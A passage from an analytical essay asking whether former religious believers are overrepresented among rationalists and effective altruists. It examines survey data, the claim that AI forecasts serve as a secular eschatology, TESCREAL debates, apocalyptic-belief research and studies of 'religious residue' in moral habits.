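The results would be hard to interpret because a high count could arise by chance. Suppose the list contained 20 American non-believers. If they were typical nones, about 14 of them would have grown up in a religion, and 17 or more would have done so about one time in eleven. Asking how many grew up in a very religious household would be a sharper test, because the expected number is only three or four. Seven or more would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

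### How a few stories can suggest a pattern

Anyone who argues that there is no special draw still has to explain why so many people think they see one. Part of the explanation is that newcomers reasonably observe that these communities include many former believers, but compare the communities with the wrong group.

Nones make up 29 per cent of American adults, and 17 per cent of them grew up in a very religious household, so about 5 per cent of all adults are nones from such a home. Someone with 60 acquaintances in ordinary life would know roughly three of these people. If the same person joined a group of typical nones and got to know 60 of its members, roughly ten would be from very religious homes. They would correctly notice the increase, but any group of non-believers would have had the same effect. To tell whether rationalists are unusual, they would need to compare them with another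 group of atheists.

Also, only some of the people who leave a religion have a story to tell about it. In Alper and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of people who had left a religion and now had none said an important reason was that they had stopped believing its teachings. But 44 per cent said that religion wasn't important in their life, and 42 per cent said they had gradually drifted away. Respondents could choose several reasons, so these groups overlap. Still, someone who only drifted away has little to tell, and friends may never find out that this person used to go to church.

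Unhappy memories of religion are common among non-believers in general. Among people raised in a religion, 69 per cent of those whose experience was mostly negative now have no religion, compared with 10 per cent of those whose experience was mostly positive. Alper and colleagues point out that the bad experience may have caused people to leave, or that leaving may have soured their memory of it. Either way, even a group recruited at random from the country's non-believers will hear more complaints about childhood religion than the public does.

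Writing multiplies the effect, because thousands of people can read one post about losing a faith and each may later recall it as evidence that such histories are common. The LessWrong post by someone from a devout Mormon family and the forum post that likens the Mormon church to AI safety are both memorable. A reader of both could easily conclude that the movement was full of people with Mormon connections, although only six respondents to the 2023 survey gave a Mormon background.

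Most Americans who leave their childhood religion do so by the age of 30, according to Alper and colleagues, and many people also discover rationalist writing as students or young adults. Some members will therefore have left a church shortly before they found LessWrong even if the two events were unrelated. Looking back, they may conclude that rationalism took the place of their religion. Comparing how soon former believers and never-religious people of the same age found the community would help to distinguish a real connection from a coincidence of age.

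## The view that AI futures replace religious hope and fear

Some former believers say that predictions about AI took the place of the religion they had left, and several critics think this explains much of the predictions' appeal. A child in a devout Christian family learns that history is heading towards a judgement, that the saved will live for ever, and that what people do now affects where they end up. The critics argue that an adult who stops believing loses this story but may still want one like it, and can find it in scientific terms in forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In these forecasts, machines may soon kill everyone or else abolish disease, ageing and want, and people alive today will settle which. On this view, the forecasts are a secular eschatology, or account of how history ends, and should especially attract people who have lost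 a religious one.

The argument could fail at several points. Many people who drifted away from religion probably attended services for years without thinking much about the end of the world. A child who was frightened of hell may be relieved to stop believing in it and not want another such story. And stories about AI futures might appeal just as much to people who never had a religion, in which case their appeal would help explain why people worry about AI, but not why many of those people would be former believers.

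Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether AI futures resemble religious ones, whether the resemblance attracts former believers, and whether it is a reason to doubt the forecasts. Most writing on the subject is about the first question.

### Torres and O'Gieblyn

One of the plainest personal accounts comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres left their childhood evangelical faith and then embraced transhumanism, a movement to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan with technology. Torres has acknowledged that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI and the future of civilisation alongside prominent transhumanists. They have since turned against these ideas and call themselves an "ardent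 apostate".

Torres gave a more ordinary reason in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Sirius (2023). They had come across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it, and their second published paper was a critique of it. They changed their mind largely because they thought the technologies were inevitable, so it made more sense to join the transhumanists and steer the project than to oppose it. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can have an argument for a view and also a need that makes them want to accept it. But one might expect someone with such a need to like transhumanism from the start, and Torres began by attacking it. People who regret a belief also have some reason to attribute it to a need.

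Meghan O'Gieblyn, an American writer, went to a Bible college whose teachers had embraced a resurgent Calvinism. According to On the Media's *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, they believed in a God she couldn't accept. In The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, she recalls reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006, a few years after dropping out. Kurzweil predicts a singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. O'Gieblyn compares his division of history into epochs with the theology she had studied. She concludes that transhumanists' theories about the future are "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", although few of them would admit it.

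According to the notes to a podcast interview, *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism* (Redding and O'Gieblyn, 2017), O'Gieblyn lost her faith, found transhumanism, and only then realised how similar the two were. The notes also suggest that the resemblance might attract someone because losing a faith means losing a narrative, and transhumanism, like Christianity, gives history a dramatic significance. If O'Gieblyn is right about her own case, a person can respond to the resemblance without noticing it. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test by asking people, because both its supporters and its critics would expect a rationalist to sincerely deny that AI has replaced religion for them.

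These two accounts show that some people have taken this route, but not how many, because both writers chose to write about the resemblance.

Jeremy Nixon makes a wider claim. He co-founded A.G.I. House, a shared house for programmers in San Francisco where many founders and researchers of Anthropic and OpenAI came to early gatherings. In a New York Times report of May 2026, quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), he describes meeting a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology after growing up with books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. These scientists may have lost a faith or never had one, so we can't tell from Nixon's remark whether technology replaced religion for them.

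Torres's general theory has the same gap. It attributes the new belief system to "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" who found that their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion provides. An atheist from a secular family could feel that lack as strongly as one who had left a church. If so, the theory could be right about why people adopt these ideas and still give no reason to expect former believers to be overrepresented among them.

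### How far the resemblance goes

In the interview with Religion News Service, Torres compared heaven to the future that many transhumanists hope for, in which people live for ever, suffering has ended and humanity has spread into space. They likened the singularity to the Rapture, when many evangelicals expect Christ to take believers up from the earth, and an AI apocalypse to the final judgement. Resurrection has a counterpart in cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that later technology will revive them. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* lists similar parallels from a religious point of view: both events come at a specific moment, begin a new age of peace and give people hope that death will be defeated.

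Some of these parallels are close. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a post on LessWrong, describes a future in which people upload their minds to computers, become immortal because software can last indefinitely, and live in simulations on planet-sized machines. This resembles the Christian promise of everlasting life in a remade world. Other parallels are weak, such as the expectation that something will happen at a specific moment, which is also true of an election.

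The comparison is least convincing for people who expect the worst. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, however wise or good they were, whereas in the Christian story God rewards the faithful. He also thinks laws could prevent this ending, so it isn't fixed. A defender of the argument could answer that even a terrifying story makes the present matter enormously, and that people who leave a religion miss that sense of importance. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both a promise of paradise and a warning of extinction would fit almost any dramatic belief about the future, so fitting these two gives it little support.

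Scholars of religion have mostly studied transhumanist ideas. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) argued that the study of science and religion was the best setting for understanding transhumanism's cultural significance. Sherbert's doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2024), goes further and calls the movement a survival of Christian ideology in a secular and scientific guise. *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, by Horváth and Lovász, argues for considering it a religion. They follow the psychologist William James in treating religion as a set of experiences that define and shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence or of access to hidden knowledge. This definition is so broad that a political conversion or a climb in the Himalayas might also qualify, so whether transhumanism is a religion depends more on the definition than on anything about transhumanists.

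O'Gieblyn supports her claim about origins by tracing the word "transhuman" to an 1814 English translation of Dante. This shows that the word had a religious use, but words often outlast the beliefs of the people who coined them. Atheists still say "goodbye", for example, which is a contraction of "God be with you". The biologist Julian Huxley popularized "transhumanism" much later, in 1957. Even a complete history of the ideas would not show what the people who now hold them used to believe.

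Journalists have pointed to the setting as well. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a New York Times report of 4 August, Metz (2025) called Lighthaven, the rationalists' gated complex in Berkeley, "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". He described its five buildings, its stone fountains, and the stained-glass windows in a house named after Thomas Bayes, the mathematician whose theorem rationalists use to reason about evidence. Lighthaven used to be a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, so its stained glass is weak evidence of its new owners' beliefs. Metz's report of what they believe is much better evidence. He wrote that they think AI can deliver a better life if it doesn't destroy humanity first. That belief resembles a choice between salvation and doom, but someone who had looked at the technology and thought both outcomes possible would say the same thing.

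A rationalist who posts as ZMD met Metz eight days after the report appeared. In the published transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (ZMD, 2025), ZMD complained that Metz was pushing a "rationalism as religion" angle so hard that a news article had turned into editorial comment. This objection concerns how the Times framed its facts and leaves open whether the comparison is a good one.

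Some people who want AI to advance faster use similar language. *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay in The Immanent Frame, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed. It adds that one of his lines echoes the American yard signs declaring that a household believes science is real. People can write in the form of a creed without having recited one in church.

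### TESCREAL and its critics

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL to group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians were a 1990s community that discussed AI, uploaded minds and life on other planets when such ideas were still radical. Singularitarians think the singularity would be good and want to bring it about, and cosmists foresee people merging with technology. Torres and Gebru contend that this bundle of beliefs drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres's introduction to the term in Truthdig, traces both the AI industry's boosters and its "doomers" to these common origins.

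There is good evidence that the ideas had influence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being critical to the decision to start the company. Many of the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had ties to EA, and some of Anthropic's early money came from backers associated with EA.

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, as a "clash of eschatologies" within one family. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two groups to sects. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds counterparts in the technology world for gods, moral codes and threats of damnation.

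Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL framework is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit its narrative. Torres replied that whether it is polemical depends on who is judging, that the term is new, and that people are using it more and more. The last point doesn't really address Lazar's criticism, because a label can spread quickly even if it leaves out much of the history, such as the many researchers who worked on AI as an engineering problem and took no interest in the singularity.

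In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders, because people who disagree bitterly about AI share assumptions that most of the public would find strange. Both Yudkowsky and Andreessen assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will become very odd very quickly. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. Republicans and Democrats are different parties, though both accept voting and free speech. An effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about AI while rejecting transhumanism. Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal.

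Torres concedes part of this. When Sirius suggested that most people in Silicon Valley boardrooms would not accept the entire bundle, Torres agreed that many wouldn't even use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that they were immersed in the outlook. That is a reasonable guess from someone who has spent years among these ideas, but a survey could measure how common the outlook is.

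Brennan responds to the charge of religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." This answers the vaguest version of the charge, which would also make trade unions and the Red Cross religions. It doesn't answer Torres's more specific parallels, such as the promise of immortality and the return of the dead. But neither side's argument shows whether members had a religious upbringing. Torres could be right that these seven outlooks form a religion even if every member came from a family of atheists.

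### Whether the forecasts are true

People often make the religious comparison to discredit someone. After an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Torres would place Andreessen in the same secular religion as the people he accused.

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of attitudes to climate change, notes that scholars have described climate change too as a secular eschatology, and that the Bible is full of destruction by flood and fire. These parallels have no bearing on how far the sea will rise. Brennan makes a similar point about AI, arguing that the underlying disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, because anyone who thought AI might drive humanity extinct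 within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

The resemblance could still be a reason for caution. If some people want history to have a dramatic ending, they may accept poor evidence for one, as followers of failed prophecies have done many times. The sensible response is to examine the evidence about AI more strictly, which doesn't require knowing whether the person presenting it used to be religious.

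How people act on a prediction can indicate whether they believe it. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one in seven people worldwide said they believed the end was near. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The essay suggests that such people enjoy the prediction more than they fear it, and contrasts them with climate scientists, who behave as though their warnings are true. People who change careers to work on AI safety are closer to the climate scientists in this respect, but their sincerity doesn't guarantee that they are right. Religious doomsday movements have also moved people to act, and *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) mentions that some set off political revolutions.

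### End-of-the-world beliefs among Americans

The best quantitative work on apocalyptic belief is *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). The social psychologist Matthew Billet and three co-authors developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a preregistered survey, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The survey participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, and their average age was 50.

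Each participant also read about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these measures included spending 10 per cent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

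About a third of participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take this to mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the physical destruction of the planet. The table shows how the five beliefs the questionnaire measured related to people's views of risk, and where the nonreligious participants stood.

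| Belief about the end of the world | People who held it more strongly | Nonreligious participants |
|---|---|---|
| It is close | Saw greater risk and supported more extreme action | Lowest of the groups |
| Humans will cause it | Saw greater risk | About the same as others |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less | Lowest of the groups |
| I have some control over it | Accepted more drastic intervention | No separate figure reported |
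| It will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk, yet supported more extreme action | Very low |

Together, beliefs about the end of the world accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. These figures are respectable for attitude research, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. The links remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies. The survey was observational, so it can't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes.

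Several of these results fit the AI-safety community. Its members mostly think that people will cause the catastrophe and that people can prevent it, and both beliefs go with taking risks seriously. Billet also told DW that those who see a personal role for themselves and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. Some people in AI safety have such a role, though most of them think utopia would come if catastrophe is avoided, not after it. The pattern would still help explain how people can bear a frightening forecast, whether or not they were ever religious.

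Nonreligious participants felt the end was less close than any religious group did, which is the most important result for former believers. Pew's figures, given earlier, imply that about 69 per cent of Americans without a religion grew up in one, so most of Billet's nonreligious participants had probably left a religion. If people who lost a religious account of the end commonly looked for another, one might expect this group to have felt the end was closer.

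However, former believers and people who were never religious could differ without this showing in the average. Suppose that 25 per cent of the nonreligious participants expected the world to end in their lifetime (an invented figure). The rate could be 25 per cent both among those with a religious upbringing and among those without. It could also be 30 per cent among the first group and 14 per cent among the second, since the first group makes up 69 per cent of the nonreligious participants. The published accounts don't report the two groups separately, so a twofold difference remains possible.

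The sample would also be too small to test it for AI. If the six religious groups were of equal size, the nonreligious group had about 235 members. Splitting them among five types of risk leaves about 47 who answered questions about technology, of whom perhaps 32 had a religious upbringing and 15 did not. The technology category also combined AI with disinformation, and people may worry about disinformation without believing it threatens their lives.

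Other research also finds that gloomy expectations are common in America. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies describes an "apocalyptic mindset" scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most pessimistic about America's future. The average score was roughly 0.6. This weakens the idea that such expectations need a special religious history, since people can also form them by reading the news.

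Religious belief may also soften the prospect of extinction. Levesque (2016), in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, reports five studies that compared people who believe in literal immortality with those who believe in symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's works. The literal believers were more accepting of the end of the world. Leaving a religion might therefore increase concern about AI simply by removing a consolation. Someone who no longer believes in heaven may find human extinction more dreadful than before, without wanting a new story to replace the old one. But people who were never religious also lack this consolation, so this account, too, gives former believers no special reason to be more worried than other non-believers.

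### Testimony against the hole, and people who hold both stories

Not every former believer recognises the hole that Torres describes. Skeptic's *Why Secularists Calling for a Christian Revival Are Wrong* is by someone who once believed in Christianity quite literally and later studied its history. The article criticises a group of arguments, including the "God-shaped hole" hypothesis that people who lose religion need a substitute, for relying on an idealised picture of human psychology. It adds that people who never took the doctrines literally tend to misjudge what believing them is like. One article can't outweigh the stories of Torres and O'Gieblyn, but it is the same kind of testimony and counts against the hypothesis.

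Religious transhumanists are a further difficulty for this view. Torres and Sirius both mention that some transhumanists are Mormons, and there are Christian transhumanists with their own podcast, which interviewed O'Gieblyn. They still have the religious story, so they can't have taken up the technological one to replace it. The podcast's host read O'Gieblyn's essay as the story of someone on "a strange, winding path back to Christianity" (Redding, 2017, *Meghan O'Gieblyn loses her faith, discovers Christian Transhumanism*). Redding treats the resemblance between the two stories as a reason to believe both.

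A defender of the replacement argument could say that religious transhumanists are rare, and O'Gieblyn does describe most transhumanists as atheists. Religious transhumanists do not rule out replacement as a motive for others, but their existence suggests that the resemblance might also attract people through familiarity. Someone who has learned to expect history to end in judgement and paradise may find a similar prediction about machines easier to take seriously, whether or not they still believe what they learned. If so, the prediction should attract practising Christians from churches that preach about the end times as well as people who have left those churches. Very few such Christians are on LessWrong, but this wouldn't count against the explanation, because a website so openly hostile to religion would put most of them off before they reached the essays on AI.

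## The view that religious moral habits carry over

Familiarity may affect conduct as well as beliefs about the future. A child in a devout family can learn that every choice matters, that part of the family's income belongs to God, and that other people need saving. According to the religious residue hypothesis, such lessons can persist after people stop believing the doctrine behind them. An adult raised this way who no longer believes in God may therefore find the demands of effective altruism (EA) fairly normal, while someone from a secular home may find them extreme.

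The philosopher Peter Singer gave a secular argument for these demands in 1972. He argued that people ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone in a rich country who followed this principle would probably give away a large part of their income. The argument doesn't depend on God, so the carry-over view has to be about who finds the principle easy to accept and live by.

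### Giving, vocation and guilt

The closest parallel is the tithe, a tenth of one's income paid to the church. The LessWrong writer from a devout Mormon family in Utah listed it among the church's demands. Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income, until they retire, to the charities they think do the most good. Both involve a standing promise and the same fraction of income. But a tenth is also an obvious round number, and a church doesn't ask its members to compare the church with other recipients.

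Few practising Christians give a tenth of their income. In 2022 Vesa Hautala, the research coordinator of EA for Christians, surveyed 400 Christians in the United States and Britain who took part in both public and private religious activities. About 14 per cent had given a tenth or more of their income to a church the year before, and 9 per cent had given that much to other charities. A quarter said they aspired to live on as little as possible and give the rest away. The tithing parallel therefore fits Mormons and some evangelicals much better than it fits people with a Christian upbringing in general.

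The second parallel is between missionary work and choosing a career for its impact. Many young Mormons spend 18 months or two years as missionaries. The EA organisation 80,000 Hours advises people on how to use their careers to help others. Both practices rest on the idea that people should devote years of their lives to meeting others' needs.

Yet most of Hautala's respondents didn't think about work this way. When they ranked five considerations in choosing a career, 16 per cent put social impact first and 30 per cent put it last, more than put any other consideration last. Only a quarter agreed that their career was their most important resource for improving the world. There was no comparison group, so non-Christians might care even less about social impact. Still, it seems unlikely that churches give most of their members this habit when most of the respondents don't report having it.

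The third parallel is scrupulosity, an anxious fear of moral failure. The writer from Utah said guilt kept people praying and reading scripture. Religions that produce such guilt usually also relieve it through confession or forgiveness, and someone who has paid the tithe has at least met that obligation. Singer's principle has no such limit, because another donation could nearly always help someone. A former believer could therefore still feel the guilt without having a way to relieve it. If so, the 10 per cent pledge might appeal partly because it sets a limit.

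This view is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) observed that there was little research on the more negative features of religion that linger after people leave. In interviews for *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, young people recalled being terrified that leaving the church would send them to hell. The researchers place this fear at the start of deconversion, before mourning and then adaptation. Fear of hell also differs from fear of not doing enough for strangers.

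People who were never religious can also feel the second fear, simply because they find Singer's argument convincing. Torres and O'Gieblyn, the two former evangelicals who wrote about transhumanism, described losing a story about the future, so their accounts don't show whether a sense of duty survived. A better test would be to give effective altruists a standard scrupulosity questionnaire and compare former believers with members who were never religious and have been involved for the same length of time.

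### The religious-residue studies

The main evidence that anything carries over comes from the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues. They call people who used to identify as religious "dones". According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, Van Tongeren gives three reasons why religion might still influence people who have left it: it supplies a framework for thinking, it forms habits, and people who leave often keep religious friends. He knows former believers who still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say grace.

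*Religious residue* (2021) reports three studies. The first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom were formerly religious. Participants rated how helpful they were to others and answered questions about their social values and attitudes to God. The preregistered second study had 1,626 participants from the same places, divided about equally between currently, formerly and never religious people. They could also donate part of their payment to Save the Children, or volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey.

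In both studies, currently religious people rated themselves most helpful, followed by the formerly religious and then the never-religious. Donations followed the same order. Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that currently religious volunteers offered more extra time than either of the other groups, but the full order didn't hold. A consistent order doesn't mean the gaps are large, since averages can fall in this order even when many never-religious people give more than most believers.

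Young's main objection is that participants answered questions about their religious identity first. This may have reminded current and former believers of the generosity their religion expected, and so inflated their scores. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely, because the participants answered many other questions as well. Researchers could test the objection by collecting donations before asking about religion.

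The third study used an annual panel of 31,604 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2017. In a given year, volunteers who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. The researchers take this as support for the view that religious habits carry over. But people who leave a religion presumably keep most of their habits, including those unrelated to religion. To show that religion had a lasting effect, one would have to test whether volunteers who left a religion quit at a different rate from volunteers who never had one.

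In *Civic Lessons That Last*, Lim and Wiertz (2024) followed young Americans into adulthood. They found that identifying with a religion in youth may increase secular volunteering later, even among people who are no longer religious. Attending services in youth increased volunteering only for religious groups, mostly by making people more religious as adults. These findings fit poorly with the idea that religion instills habits through repeated practice, since attendance is the part of religion that looks most like repeated practice. They fit better with the idea that people continue to see themselves as people who help.

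Other results are weaker or negative:

- *Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates* (2024) found that Americans who were religious at 16 and later left gave less money, gave less often and were less likely to have volunteered recently than those who stayed. It compares leavers with stayers, so it leaves open whether they still give more than people who were never religious.
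- *Religious Pro-Sociality* used games in which 766 Spaniards divided money. Non-religious players were less generous than religious ones, but two subgroups of non-religious players did not differ from each other, which the researchers count against the theory that parents pass on these values.
- *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), an academic poster about 1,304 American adults, reports no differences between current, former and never-religious people in moral values related to cooperation, such as duty to family and deference.

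The poster also reports that only 20 per cent of the formerly religious participants said they had been deeply committed. If residue is confined to such people, averaging over everyone who left will dilute it. If the committed fifth differed from the never-religious by half a standard deviation, a noticeable gap, and the rest didn't differ at all, the overall difference would be a tenth of a standard deviation. A survey with about 435 people in each group would detect that only about three times in ten. So the null result doesn't rule out a real effect among people from strict backgrounds, who are the ones the carry-over view is mostly about.

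### Which values persist, and for how long

*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) examined moral foundations, the concerns people draw on in moral judgement (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Across samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people, current believers generally endorsed these foundations most, former believers less, and never-religious people least. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021) made the same comparison for personal values. Two of the researchers summarise both papers in *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, an article in The Conversation.

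Former believers valued security, conformity and tradition more than people who had never been religious. For benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of others, the difference was not statistically significant. These results weaken residue as an explanation for EA, because EA emphasizes benevolence, especially towards strangers, and places little value on conformity or tradition. The low traditionalism scores in AE Studio's surveys are consistent with this. The donations to Save the Children are better evidence for the view than the differences in values.

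The effect on values was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent among people who had left Catholicism or mainline Protestantism. It also seemed to fade with time, as people who had left longer ago more closely resembled those who had never been religious. Respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were about 30 on average, so many of the former believers among them may have left recently enough for some of the effect to remain. If the carry-over view is right, members who left 20 years ago should feel these duties less strongly than recent leavers do, unless the community now reinforces them.

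The long-term studies are less independent than they look. Lim and Wiertz used the National Study of Youth and Religion, an American project, and the 2,071 young people in the moral-foundations study probably came from it too. An oddity in that sample could therefore affect several findings.

Dones and LessWrong users also differ in belief in God. Van Tongeren classifies people by whether they call themselves religious, and many people who don't call themselves religious still believe in God, while most LessWrong respondents do not. A done who still expects God to judge how they treat the poor has a current religious reason to donate, so their generosity need not be a habit left over from their former religion. The results would be much more informative here if researchers reported them separately for atheist dones.

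Some religious habits that persist after people leave religion would not lead them to effective altruist causes such as malaria charities. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren found support across three studies with 2,214 participants for the idea that former believers keep some preference for buying religious products.

### Reaction against the old religion

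People who leave a religion may also turn against what it taught. *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by the political scientists Ayse Busra Topal and Spencer Kiesel, "Leftward March from Church", published in The Journal of Race, Ethnicity, and Politics. Topal and Kiesel analysed data on just over 3,500 non-religious Americans from a 2021 national survey. About 41 per cent had grown up in Christian families and 45 per cent without a religion.

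Those from Christian families were more supportive of abortion access, criminal justice reform and the Voting Rights Act, and more opposed to the Trump administration's restrictions on asylum. They were also more likely to see conservative Christians as a threat to American society. The gap in ideology depended on this sense of threat. Among people who felt little of it, a Christian upbringing made no clear difference to how conservative they were. The question in this survey, as in the LessWrong surveys, was about the family's religion, so its "former Christians" include people who never believed.

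The study recorded each person's views only once, so it can't rule out that progressive views caused some people to leave church. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), by Van Tongeren and three colleagues, has better data on the order of events. It uses eight samples with 11,017 people in total and considers three possibilities: former believers might stay relatively conservative (residue), become about as liberal as people who were never religious (departure), or become more liberal than them (reactance).

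Former believers were clearly more liberal than current believers. They were more liberal than people who had never been religious only when the researchers pooled the six adult samples, and the two samples that followed young people over time showed no such difference. In the sample that measured both religion and politics repeatedly, people tended to leave religion before their politics changed, according to *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* (Petrova, 2025). Leaving religion is therefore the best-supported explanation for the shift, with some sign of reactance among Americans who feel threatened by conservative churches.

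These findings limit the carry-over view without refuting it, since a person can drop a church's politics and keep its insistence on charity. But proponents of the view need to specify in advance which habits will persist. If giving away a tenth of one's income counts as residue and rejecting the church's teaching on abortion counts as reaction, almost anything a former believer does will fit one or the other.

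### Moral habits that suit a consequentialist

LessWrong's members have at least changed their moral theory. In 2023, 63.9 per cent of survey respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Another 16.2 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and only 5.5 per cent chose deontology, which starts from duties and rules. Only some habits from a strict religious upbringing could survive this change fairly easily.

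| Religious habit | Could a consequentialist keep it? |
|---|---|
| Giving a fixed share of income | Yes, as a practical rule, though results might justify giving more or less |
| Devoting years of work to saving others | Yes, once "saving" means preventing death or suffering |
| Examining one's conscience | Yes, with attention to harms one failed to prevent as well as wrongs one did |
| Never lying, whatever the outcome | Only if such a strict rule has the best results overall |
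| Helping fellow believers first | Only where this does the most good |
| Avoiding tea, coffee or alcohol as a religious duty | No, though health could be a new reason |
| Obeying scripture or church leaders | No |

The habits that fit best concern effort and sacrifice, while those that fit worst concern authority and purity. Someone could reject nearly everything specific to their old religion and still feel that an unproductive evening is a moral failure. A respondent who ticks "consequentialism" may also follow fairly rigid rules in daily life, because the label describes a theory, not how a person behaves.

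Some people who are still religious also think in consequentialist terms. In Hautala's survey, 55 per cent of practising Christians agreed that the right thing to do is always what helps everyone the most, and two thirds would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Yet only 13 per cent agreed that it is acceptable to cause harm when this is necessary to help others, which is what diverting the trolley does. People evidently apply different principles depending on how a question is put. Churchgoers and LessWrong readers may differ less in their moral thinking than those labels suggest.

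### From the studies to the communities

As far as is known, none of these studies sampled rationalists or effective altruists. Religious residue could matter more or less in a small movement than in the general public.

A small average difference can matter more at the extremes. Suppose EA attracts only people who are unusually willing to make sacrifices for strangers, at least two standard deviations above the never-religious average. About 2.3 per cent of never-religious people meet that standard. If former believers average a fifth of a standard deviation higher, 3.6 per cent of them meet it, so they would be about 1.6 times as likely to join. Among American nones, 69 per cent were raised in a religion. If the same share of non-believers outside the movement were former believers, they would make up 78 per cent of non-believers inside it.

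A moderate effect from leftover religious moral habits could be real, but the current surveys would struggle to detect it. The estimated share of LessWrong's non-believers who came from religious families spans a range of about ten percentage points, before accounting for sampling error. The EA Survey has no published figures on religious upbringing, though it covers the movement where a habit of giving should matter most.

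But this calculation assumes that people join because they are willing to sacrifice. Many people find LessWrong through fan fiction, a blog or a friend, and reading it requires no sacrifice. The carry-over view should fit people who take the giving pledge or change careers best, and casual readers worst. Finding equal shares of former believers among non-believing pledgers and other non-believers in EA would count heavily against it.

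### Practising Christians in effective altruism

Some effective altruists are still religious, so losing one's faith can't be a requirement for joining. This fits the idea that religious moral training prepares people for EA. But a large majority of EA's members are not religious, which counts against the idea that generosity learned in church is the main thing drawing people to the movement. If it were, believers should be common in EA, because they were the most generous group in the residue studies.

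Something must therefore be keeping believers out. Hautala reports, from a small community survey and organisers' impressions, that most Christians in EA are Protestants, ranging from conservative evangelicals to liberals, and that few are very conservative. Hautala suggests this is because fundamentalists tend to keep apart from non-Christians, distrust mainstream science on evolution, and may expect the Second Coming within decades, which would make planning for the far future pointless. EA's left-leaning culture may also put them off. One reader commented that EA is "culturally San Franciscan", with plenty of polyamory and cryonics, and asked why Southern Baptists would want to join.

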